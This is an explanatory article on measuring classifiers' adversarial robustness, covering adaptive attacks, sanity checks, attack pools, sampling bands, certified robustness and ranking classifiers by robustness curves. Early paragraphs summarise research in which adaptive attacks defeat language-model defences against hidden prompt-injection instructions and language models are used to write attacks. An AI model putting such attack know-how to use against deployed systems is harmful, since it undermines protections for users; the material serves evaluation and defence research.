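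The share of new defences whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). But when Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen recent defences, they lowered the accuracy of every one substantially below the published figure. Their attacks required no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had used.

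Many designers had reused an attack that worked against an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had chosen a loss that was a poor measure of whether an attack succeeded, so the classifier could still be correct on the input with the highest loss. Tramèr and colleagues found no single attack that would have worked on all thirteen defences, and concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. They also concluded that the original tests had failed to show the value of the ideas behind the defences, but not that those ideas were worthless.

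Researchers have since tried to automate the work with language models. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave models the paper and code for a defence and asked for a working attack. One system succeeded on 75 per cent of simplified teaching examples but only 13 per cent of real research code, and the best system on real code reached 21 per cent. These figures are for models from early 2025 and are now out of date. The paper also reports that later analysis showed more than thirty published defences to be ineffective.

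Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness to small changes in images is still largely unsolved, that many evaluations still lack rigour, and that language models make both problems harder. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2026) tested twelve recent defences for language models. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

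*AutoDojo* (2026) examines defences against instructions hidden in the material that a language model reads. Five of them kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero. An attack that adapted based only on whether each attempt had worked regained success against four of the five, but not the fifth. Fixed attacks are still useful as a baseline, as Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out, but they leave out what a determined attacker would do next.

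The same mistake has appeared in research on privacy. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) covers attacks that extract private information about a model's training data. Researchers had tested new defences using attacks with fixed methods and settings, and those attacks recovered substantially more information after simple adaptive changes.

### Checks that expose a weak attack

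An attack that fails for technical reasons often leaves signs in the results. The 2019 guidelines list many checks, three of which apply directly to a robustness curve.

Unless a classifier always gives the same answer, its curve must reach zero when attack strength is unlimited, because the attacker can then replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If the measured curve levels off above zero, the attack is faulty. Evaluators should therefore keep increasing attack strength until accuracy reaches zero, even if no real attacker would go that far. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 per pixel can turn any picture plain grey, so evaluators know in advance that no classifier can do better than guessing at that strength.

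The curve must also never rise, and it must not lie above the result for random changes of the same size. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes on each input. If a random change causes an error on an input where the attack failed, the attack needs improvement. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the attack is good.

Other checks compare attacks with each other. An attack with many steps should do at least as much damage as a one-step attack, and an attack that uses the gradient should normally beat one that doesn't. The evaluator should make these comparisons input by input, because averages can hide cases where the weaker attack succeeds and the stronger one fails.

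*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a published evaluation that failed such a check. The defence, Sabre, appeared more accurate under 100 steps of PGD than under a one-step attack. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* traces a similar oddity to step size. On network-traffic records, the one-step attack gave a neural network an index of 0.713. Ten steps of PGD gave 0.776 with a step size of 0.005 and 0.674 with a step size of 0.1. Ten steps of 0.005 can move a feature by at most 0.05, although the test allowed changes up to 0.3.

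Evaluators should also double the number of steps and check whether accuracy falls further. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), a paper on a new defence, accuracy under PGD kept falling as the steps rose from 10 to 100. The paper reasonably treats this as a sign that the gradients are informative, but by the 2019 guidelines it also means that the search had not finished. The paper adds gradient-free attacks and attacks developed on a different model, and does not present its AutoAttack result as the worst case.

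A result that stops changing doesn't prove that the attack is good either. When the researchers gave ZOO ten times as many steps against XGBoost on the phishing data, the index stayed at 0.920 because the attack was getting no useful information. Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that an ineffective defence could pass all of it.

### A curve that rises

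Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, measured a curve for a neural network that classifies chest X-rays as Covid-19, other pneumonia or normal. They used a one-step attack on 150 images, 50 from each class, and defined the attack's strength as the largest change to any pixel.

| Attack strength | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.3% | none given |
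| 0.021 | 62.0% | 54.2–69.8% |
| 0.043 | 64.0% | 56.3–71.7% |
| 0.064 | 60.0% | 52.2–67.8% |
| 0.150 | 43.3% | 35.4–51.3% |
| 0.300 | 34.7% | 27.1–42.3% |

The paper describes the decline as monotonic, but accuracy rises from 62.0 to 64.0 per cent between strengths 0.021 and 0.043. The difference is three images, from 93 correct to 96.

Sampling error does not explain the rise from 0.021 to 0.043, even though the two intervals overlap almost completely, because Gabriel and Yusuf attacked the same 150 images at every strength. The true curve cannot rise on any fixed set of images. Unless the classifier's answers varied between runs, the attack failed at 0.043 on at least three images where it had succeeded at 0.021. A one-step attack can fail this way because a larger step may pass over a region where the classifier is wrong and land where it is right again.

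Sampling error does matter when asking whether this attack usually does worse at 0.043 than at 0.021 on X-rays in general. A difference of three images is too small to show this, because even if only three results changed, all three would go the same way by chance one time in four. Results may also differ slightly between runs, since another table in the paper gives 61.3 per cent at strength 0.021, which is one image fewer.

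The simplest fix is to carry the lower figure forward, so that accuracy at 0.043 is at most 62.0 per cent. Checking the results image by image might lower it further, because the stronger attack may have fooled the classifier on some images where the weaker one failed. It is better to repeat the test with many steps or a minimum-norm attack.

The right-hand end of the curve also suggests a weak attack. At strength 0.3, accuracy is 34.7 per cent, close to the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing, and the paper calls this complete collapse. An attacker who can steer the classifier towards wrong answers should push accuracy well below that. The curve doesn't strictly fail the first check, because 0.3 is not unlimited strength, but the attack may be scrambling the images more than steering the answers.

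The fall from 89.3 to 62.0 per cent is still good evidence of fragility, because it is far larger than the sampling error and a better attack could only make it larger. The gradual decline from 62 to 35 per cent is much weaker evidence of graceful degradation, because a better attack might make accuracy collapse at a strength where this one left most images correctly classified.

### Keeping the best result for each input

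Different attacks often succeed on different inputs. Suppose one attack beats inputs 1 to 5 out of ten and another beats inputs 4 to 8. Each attack alone leaves the classifier with 50 per cent accuracy, but an attacker who can use both leaves it with only 20 per cent. The evaluator should therefore record the best attack for each input before averaging over the inputs. Averaging the two attacks' results would give 50 per cent, which is the accuracy against an attacker who uses only one of them.

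Pooling also helps when the attackers are language models. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) used three to attack other models. Together the three found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, although they also had three times as many attempts.

AutoAttack is the usual pool of attacks for image classifiers. It runs two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, then an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, then Square Attack. It needs no tuning, which makes results easy to compare. RobustBench bases its ranking on AutoAttack at one reference strength for each data set and each way of measuring the size of a change. On CIFAR-10, for example, one reference strength allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255.

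A fixed set of attacks can still miss weaknesses in a new kind of defence. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) argues that AutoAttack and similar methods severely overestimate the robustness of one recent family of defences, because they optimise an objective that doesn't match what counts as a successful attack on those defences. An evaluator who has only AutoAttack's result cannot tell how far that result is from the worst case.

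Scionis and colleagues approach this problem by measuring how close each attack comes to the best result of a large pool. For each input they take the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found. They call the curve drawn from these distances the attack frontier. An attack's closeness to it, the Attack Optimality Index, is

index = (C × S − A) / (C × S − F),

where C is the clean accuracy, S is the strength at which the frontier reaches zero, and A and F are the areas up to S under the attack's curve and the frontier. C × S is the area that an attack would leave if it never succeeded on an input that the classifier gets right. The index is therefore the share of the frontier's damage that the attack achieves.

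Here is a small example with three inputs, all correctly classified when nobody is attacking:

| | Distance found by attack 1 | Distance found by attack 2 | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Second input | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Third input | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Area up to strength 3 | 2.17 | 2.67 | 2 |
| Index | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1 |

The frontier reaches zero at strength 3, so the distance of 4 counts as 3. Attack 2 is much weaker than the other attack, but without it the evaluator would overestimate the robustness of the second and third inputs.

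### Spending a limited number of queries

The pool of Scionis and colleagues contains seven minimum-norm methods. Most run from five random starting points, and all can target each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Each run may use up to 1,000 queries per input, where a query is one pass through the network to compute either its answer or a gradient. Doing all the runs therefore takes a lot of computation.

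A simple algorithm chooses a combination of attacks that needs fewer queries. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever run raises the average index most per added query. Scionis and colleagues stopped it at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per input. Each combination extends the one before, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue if the result is unclear. The added queries can lower the measured curve but cannot raise it.

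They built the combinations on 17 image classifiers and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each classifier and measure of size. The average index on the 13 held-out classifiers was within 0.4 percentage points of that on the 17, so the choice of attacks carried over to new classifiers. AutoAttack returns no distances, so they ran it at about ten strengths for each classifier and joined the points with straight lines. The first three columns of numbers are averages over the held-out classifiers.

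| How strength is measured | Index, AutoAttack | Index, 4,000 queries | Index, 12,000 queries | Whole curve: models on which 12,000 queries match or beat AutoAttack | Same comparison at the reference strength only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Euclidean length | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Largest single change | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

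The new combinations help most when strength is measured by Euclidean length. For one ImageNet model, robust accuracy at the reference strength was 20.3 per cent under AutoAttack and 15.5 per cent under the 12,000-query combination. When strength is measured by the largest single change, AutoAttack did slightly better at the reference strength, by 0.2 points on average. Scionis and colleagues suggest that attacks for this measure have little room left to improve because researchers use it so often.

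The largest combination always used more queries than AutoAttack, which used between 192 and 7,006 per input on the held-out models. But each AutoAttack run measures only one point on the curve, so the evaluator has to run it again for every further point. AutoAttack is still a good choice for a test at one agreed strength on the largest-change measure. The minimum-norm combinations are more useful for measuring the shape of the curve, and they also cover attacks that change only a few pixels, for which the study had no AutoAttack result to compare.

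An index of 99.6 per cent means an attack comes close to the best result of this pool, which may be far from the true curve. If the pool for XGBoost contained only ZOO, ZOO would score 100 per cent and the curve would be almost level. Scionis and colleagues use only gradient-based attacks with full access to the model, and they acknowledge that this pool cannot faithfully test defences that obscure gradients. To test such a defence, an evaluator should add gradient-free attacks and attacks designed for that defence, then recalculate the frontier.

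### Sampling error

Even a perfect attack measures the curve only on the inputs in the test set. If the evaluator draws n inputs independently at random, a standard result called the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the measured curve is likely to stray from the curve that the same attack would give on all possible inputs. The chance of a gap larger than t at any strength is at most 2e^(−2nt²). Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives

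t = √(ln 40 / 2n).

With 1,000 inputs, t is 0.043, so a 95 per cent band for the whole curve extends about 4.3 percentage points either way. The band would extend about 11 points either way with the 150 X-rays and about 1.4 with 10,000 inputs. At a single strength chosen in advance, 1,000 inputs give a margin of at most about 3.1 points. The band for the whole curve is wider because it has to hold at every strength at once. An evaluator needs that wider band before making claims about the curve's shape.

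These margins do not apply when an evaluator compares two attacks on the same images. If one attack leaves 20.3 per cent of the images correctly classified and another leaves 15.5 per cent, the classifier's robust accuracy on those images is at most 15.5 per cent, however the evaluator chose them.

The band also doesn't account for damaging changes that the attack missed, so the true curve may lie below its lower edge. Suppose an owner requires robust accuracy of at least 50 per cent at strength 1, and the evaluator tests 1,000 inputs. A measured value of 45 per cent is enough to reject the classifier, because even the upper edge of the band is below 50. If the measured value is 60 per cent, the lower edge is above 55, but that isn't enough to accept the classifier, because a better attack might reduce the figure to 40.

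## Proving how far performance can fall

A certificate proves that no change up to a stated strength alters the classifier's answer, whereas a failed attack leaves open whether another attack would succeed. Certified accuracy at strength s is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate for at least s. The definition requires correctness because a certificate shows only that an answer is stable. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a classifier can be certifiably wrong throughout a neighbourhood.

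Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack together bracket the true value. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, write this as

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

A method that could always find either a proof or a damaging change would close the gap. For common neural networks this problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known such method can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Practical methods therefore sometimes fail to certify a robust input.

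### One network between two bounds

*LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) reports both bounds for CPL XL, a CIFAR-10 network with 236 million parameters. The attack strength, measured as the Euclidean length of the change to the image, is 36/255, or about 0.14. An attack of this strength can change one pixel value by 36 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or 100 values by 3.6 steps each.

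| Measure | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 78.5% |
| Correct under AutoAttack | 71.3% |
| Correct and certified | 64.4% |

The true robust accuracy on these images is between 64.4 and 71.3 per cent. For the remaining 6.9 per cent of images, the attack found no damaging change, but the certificate was too small to rule one out. An owner can accept the network if they need 60 per cent accuracy and reject it if they need 75 per cent, but deciding whether it meets a requirement of 68 per cent would take a better attack or a better proof. Accuracy under attack is at least 7.2 and at most 14.1 points lower than clean accuracy.

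The two bounds must use the same unit of attack strength and cover the same inputs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certificates that limit the Euclidean length of the change to an input with attacks that limit the largest change to any one feature. Its attack figures cover only records that the classifier got right before the attack, while its certified figures cover all records. The paper calls the comparison a consistency check, and the gap of up to 30 points does not bracket the classifier's true performance under attack.

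Converting a certificate from Euclidean distance to a limit on the change in each feature can shrink it greatly. With d features, a Euclidean certificate of radius R covers changes of up to R/√d to every feature at once. For a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.5 covers changes of only about 2.3/255 per pixel value. Covering RobustBench's reference strength of 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74.

### Randomised smoothing

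Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that comes with certificates. The new classifier's answer is the class that the original gives most often to noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify an input as follows:

1. Choose a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each feature.
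2. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most common class.
3. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that class.
4. From this count, calculate a lower bound p on the probability of the class, allowing a 0.1 per cent chance that the true probability is below p.
5. If p is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ from the noise tests. Step 3 requires fresh copies because reusing those from step 2 would give too high an estimate for a class that came out on top by luck.

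The radius is the distance an attack must move the input to change the majority answer in the worst case. The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and an attack moves the whole cloud. If a share p of the cloud is classified as "cat", that share falls fastest when the boundary of the "cat" region is flat and the attack moves straight toward it. By the formula for linear classifiers, such a boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the input, so "cat" keeps its majority until the attack has moved the input that far. With any other boundary, the attack would have to move the input farther. For a linear classifier, the certificate would equal the minimal distance if p were known exactly.

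Suppose σ is 0.25. The radius then depends on the count in step 3:

| Copies given the top class, out of 100,000 | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.495 | none (abstain) |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.06 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.32 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 0.57 |
| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

This formula treats all the other classes as one class. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) discusses the more general form, σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up class. If p is 0.45 and q is 0.2, the simple formula gives no certificate, but the general one gives a radius of 0.36σ.

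The certificates apply to an ideal classifier that uses the exact probabilities. In practice, the owner can run only a limited number of noisy copies and has to abstain when the vote is close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12 per cent of images with 100 copies and on 1 per cent with 10,000. They warn that an attacker can force many more abstentions without leaving the certified radius. If messages go to human reviewers when the classifier abstains, a spammer could overload the reviewers while every certificate still holds.

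Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with calculation and reports a nearly tenfold speed-up.

### A cliff that comes from the sample size

In the table above, the radius stops at 0.95 even when all 100,000 copies get the same answer. With n copies and an error allowance α, the highest lower bound the count can give is α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies and an allowance of 0.1 per cent, this is about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that is about 3.8. No input can therefore get a radius above 3.8σ, so the certified curve drops to zero there even for a classifier that always gives the same answer, whose true curve never falls.

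Sun and colleagues give certified accuracies for CIFAR-10 networks trained on noisy images, which show the effect clearly:

| Noise level σ | Largest possible radius | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 32.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 34.0% | 23.7% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 3.81 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 29.4% | 23.8% | 9.2% | 6.0% |

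The zeros in the row for σ = 0.25 mean only that this number of copies can't certify anything at those strengths. They don't show that the classifier collapses between strengths 0.75 and 1.0. An evaluator should mark the largest possible radius on the plot and draw no conclusions about the curve's shape beyond it. Using more copies helps very little, since a million would raise the limit only from 3.8σ to about 4.35σ.

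A larger σ raises the limit, but clean accuracy falls from 81.3 to 51.5 per cent across the three rows. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also shows that the certified radius of an input in a narrow decision region first grows with σ and then falls to zero, because heavy noise shrinks the region until it vanishes.

### Networks with a bounded slope

Other certificates come from limiting how fast a network's scores can change. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving its input by a distance r never moves its output by more than L × r. A classifier gives each class a score, and its margin is the gap between the highest score and the next. When the list of scores moves by a distance of 1, the gap between two of them narrows by at most √2, which happens when one falls and the other rises equally. The answer therefore cannot change within

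radius = margin / (√2 × L).

The evaluator needs only one pass through the network to calculate this radius, and the result involves no sampling error.

A large margin is evidence of robustness only if the network's Lipschitz constant L is known and small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but changing the image by about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

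The constants of a network's layers multiply, so twenty layers that each double distances give a bound of about a million. That bound is usually far too pessimistic, so certificates based on it are tiny. Designers therefore build each layer so that it cannot stretch distances, for example by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve length. Training also has to reward large margins. Standard attention layers, a core part of most language models, have no finite constant. Brau and colleagues describe a method for other text classifiers that certifies a number of edits, which is closer to what a spam filter needs.

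In a network of this kind, the margin on every input declines gradually by construction. If an evaluator measures performance by the average margin, the worst-case curve falls by at most √2 × L × (t − s) between any two attack strengths s < t, so it degrades gracefully in the bounded-slope sense. Accuracy has no such guarantee, because it counts the inputs whose margins are still positive. If all the margins were equal, accuracy could drop to zero at a single attack strength.

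Randomised smoothing also limits a slope. Let f(x) be the probability that the classifier assigns a certain class to x after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added. Then Φ⁻¹(f(x)) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Because f has no simple formula, it has to be estimated by sampling.

Faults in the program that calculates a certificate can also make the certificate false. Brau and colleagues report that a formal check found exploitable faults in the reference code for GloRo, a method of training and certifying Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42 per cent of a test set of handwritten digits at strength 1.58, although attacks of that strength succeeded on more images than the code had left uncertified. One common cause of such errors is a procedure that approaches a layer's constant from below.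 If it stops early, L is too small and the radius too large. Evaluators should therefore also attack certified inputs, because a single success within the certified radius exposes a fault.

### The average certified radius

Papers on smoothing often summarise the certified curve by the average certified radius, which counts a misclassified input as zero. Like the mean minimal distance, this average equals the area under its curve. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 smoothing papers from leading conferences. Ten claimed the best results so far with customised models, and seven of those based the claim on this average alone, without an improvement at every radius.

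The average is very sensitive to easy inputs. For example, with σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.7 to an input's radius. Raising p from zero to 0.76 on a hard input adds the same amount, although only this second change corrects a mistake. Raising p from zero to 0.49 on the hard input adds nothing.

The ranking can also depend on the number of noisy copies. In an example from Sun and colleagues, σ is 1 and the data contain two equally common classes. One classifier always gives the same answer, so it is wrong on half the inputs. The other is right on 90 per cent of the noisy copies of every input, so it makes no mistakes after smoothing.

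| Noisy copies per input | Average radius, constant answer | Average radius, 90% right on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 copies, the useless classifier stays ahead.

A higher average certified radius can hide a loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Sun and colleagues built a training method to exploit the average. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, it raised the average radius from 0.562 to 0.760 and certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 9.4 to 29.0 per cent, but clean accuracy fell from 68.7 to 59.3 per cent. An owner who expects only weak attacks would be better off with the network that has the lower average.

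Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. If everyone uses the same number of copies and error allowance, researchers can report the best certified accuracy that any noise level achieves at each radius. This compares training methods fairly, but the result is not the curve of any one classifier, since an owner has to choose one noise level, σ, before using the classifier. When the number of copies varies, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of p over the test inputs, estimated with many copies. One model is then better than another if, for every value from 0.5 to 1, more of its inputs have a p at least that high.

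They also want researchers to stop treating σ as a fixed setting. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) goes beyond a single global noise level. Varying the noise requires care because the proof of the radius assumes the same noise at the original input and at every attacked version of it. Sun and colleagues note that early methods with varying noise usually broke the guarantee.

### The best certified results and their cost

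Lipschitz networks have improved quickly. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing*, introduced a network called BRONet. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, then found a cheaper way to keep matrices orthogonal during training, which let them build much larger networks. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with strength measured by Euclidean length:

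| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

In the last row, certified accuracy falls steadily, by 11 to 13 points at each step. It is a proven lower bound, and the true accuracy curve above it may have a different shape.

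The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in PRBench had a clean accuracy of 94.85 per cent, only about two points above the best LipNeXt model. That gap understates the disadvantage of certified networks, because the LipNeXt model has 512 million parameters and was also trained on generated images. Without those images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5 to 85.0 per cent but lowered certified accuracy at the greatest attack strength from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent. An older network, AOL, has a certified accuracy of 49.0 per cent at that strength, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6 per cent.

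The loss of accuracy is much larger on ImageNet. A LipNeXt model with two billion parameters, trained for strength 36/255, has a clean accuracy of 57.0 per cent and a certified accuracy of 41.2 per cent. Training the same design for strength 1 lowers clean accuracy to 41.0 per cent, with 22.4 per cent certified at that strength. A smoothed model that Sun and colleagues tested, with σ = 0.5, does better, with a clean accuracy of 55.0 per cent and a certified accuracy of 44.0 per cent at strength 1. However, certifying each image requires running the network about 100,000 times, and each certificate has a 0.1 per cent chance of error.

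## Comparing classifiers and deciding which to deploy

Two classifiers can swap places as the attacker gets stronger, so a buyer who compares them at one attack strength may pick the wrong one. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, showed this with small image networks that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10. They measured strength by the largest change to any pixel value. The table gives the robust error, which is one minus the robust accuracy, for two of the networks:

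| Attack strength | Training on attacked images | Training on a robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4/255 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 8/255 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

The robust-loss method trains on a provable upper limit on the network's loss under attack. Its network is 5 points behind at the lowest attack strength and 19 points ahead at the highest. If we draw straight lines between the measured results, the curves cross at about 2/255. Papers of that time usually tested CIFAR-10 at 2, 4 or 8/255, so whether there was a clear winner could depend on which of these strengths was used. Among the four robust training methods that Risse and colleagues compared, training on attacked images came first at 1/255 and last at 8/255.

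The area under the accuracy curve summarises the whole range in one number. Between 1/255 and 8/255, it is 2.21 for the network trained on attacked images and 2.90 for the robust-loss network, in units of 1/255. Dividing by the width of the range, 7, gives average accuracies of about 32 and 41 per cent. Choosing by area would therefore mean deploying the robust-loss network, which is the wrong choice for an owner whose attackers can't exceed 1/255.

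### How often curves cross

Testing at several strengths may not rule out further crossings. Suppose nine data points lie on a line. Five belong to the class "no" and lie to the left of −10, at distances 1, 3, 3, 5 and 5 from it. Four belong to the class "yes" and lie to the right of 10, at distances 2, 2, 4 and 4 from it. One classifier has its boundary at −10 and another at 10, and both classify all nine points correctly when there is no attack.

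| Attack strength | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors with the boundary at −10 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Errors with the boundary at 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The lead changes at every step. Risse and colleagues use the same construction to prove more generally that, for any two finite lists of attack strengths with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error at every strength in the first list and the other has it at every strength in the second. So a classifier that leads at two neighbouring test strengths may fall behind between them. Accuracy can't rise as attacks get stronger, so this can't happen if the leader's accuracy at the higher strength is at least as high as the other classifier's at the lower one. For example, if the leader scores 90 and then 80 per cent and the other scores 50 and then 40, the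 curves can't cross between those two strengths. The proof relies on contrived data, so it doesn't show how often real curves cross, and in 2020 few researchers had looked. Of 22 papers on robustness from three leading conferences, 12 reported results at a single strength, and only five examined a wide range.

Risse and colleagues also found that the curves for two networks, one for handwritten digits and one for pictures of clothes, bend near the strength used in training. Both networks had been trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The curves probably bend there because training pushed the decision boundary just past the 0.1 limit around many of the training images. Risse and colleagues say only that the bend could be a sign of such overfitting, and they did not report one for their networks trained on traffic signs or CIFAR-10. An evaluator should still ask which strength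 the developer trained for and measure well beyond it, because a test at exactly that strength gives the most favorable picture of the network's robustness.

More recently, Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks and 10 ImageNet networks, nearly all trained to resist attacks, by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten strengths. When strength was measured by the Euclidean length of the perturbation, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking across the range of strengths. When it was measured by the largest change to any single input value, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places.

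For many buyers, rankings are more stable than these figures suggest. Near strength zero the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy, and at very high strengths every network's accuracy is close to zero, so a few images can decide the order. For the largest-change measure, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of curves, on ImageNet, that crossed beyond RobustBench's reference strength. Their scores imply other crossings somewhere along the curves. The CIFAR-10 network with the largest area on this measure is only third at the reference strength, with an accuracy of 66.7 per cent against 67.9 for the leader. Because its area is larger than the leader's, it must be more accurate than the leader at some other strength.

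Attack error can also make the measured curves cross when the true curves don't. Measured curves are upper limits, and an attack may come closer to the true curve for one classifier than for the other. In *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that learn from each example once and then discard it. One defence trained the classifier on attacks made against an earlier version of it. This defence looked strong against attacks developed on a different model, but collapsed under direct attacks on the final classifier. The same classifiers ranked differently under the two tests.

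One classifier is more robust than another at a given attack strength if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack, with both measured on the same inputs and the strength expressed in the same unit. No future attack can change this result for those inputs.

### Ranking by the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues propose to rank classifiers without choosing a reference strength. For each input, they find the size of the smallest change to it that damages each classifier in a pool, then keep the largest of these distances. These distances describe an imaginary classifier that is as robust on each input as the pool's best classifier for that input. They call its curve the defence frontier. Its counterpart, the attack frontier, uses the smallest distance that any attack finds. A classifier's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its own curve divided by the area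 under the defence frontier.

Here is an example with three inputs and two classifiers, C and D:

| | Distance for C | Distance for D | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second input | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Third input | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Area | 3 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| Index | 0.82 | 0.73 | 1 |

C has the higher index because one input is very hard to attack. D is at least as accurate as C at attack strengths below 1, and more accurate from 1 up to 3.

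The index always ranks the classifiers in the pool in the same order as the mean minimal adversarial distance, because the frontier's area is the same for all of them. The index adds a scale, on which D's score of 0.73 means that it achieves 73 per cent of what someone could achieve by picking the best classifier for each input. Adding a very robust classifier to the pool would lower the scores of C and D but couldn't change their order. Scores from different pools are not comparable, so Scionis and colleagues published a fixed pool for others to use.

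In the paper's own results, one CIFAR-10 network leads another 70.3 to 58.9 per cent at the Euclidean reference strength of 0.5. The curves cross at higher strengths, and the index puts the other network slightly ahead, 60.4 to 59.5 per cent. For an owner whose attackers stay near 0.5, the network with the 11-point lead is the better choice despite its lower index.

Comparing whole curves also lets an evaluator reject weak candidates early. Suppose the evaluator has already tested the current classifier with 12,000 queries per input. They can test a new candidate with 4,000 first. More queries can only lower the candidate's curve, so if it already lies below the current classifier's curve everywhere, the evaluator can skip the remaining 8,000. This is reliable only if the current classifier's measured curve is close to its true one. If a better attack would lower that curve a lot, the evaluator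 may have rejected the better classifier.

### What each summary number hides

Reports often reduce a curve to one number, and the choice of number can determine which classifier ranks higher. In the earlier example, every minimal distance is 1.0 for classifier A, while the distances for classifier B run from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2.

| Summary | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy up to strength 0.8 | 100% | 85% | A |
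| Average accuracy up to strength 2.0 | 50% | 55% | B |
| Median distance | 1.0 | 1.1 | B |
| Points lost by strength 0.2 | 0 | 10 | A |
| Strength at which accuracy drops below 80% | 1.0 | 0.6 | A |
| Strength at which accuracy drops below 50% | 1.0 | 1.2 | B |

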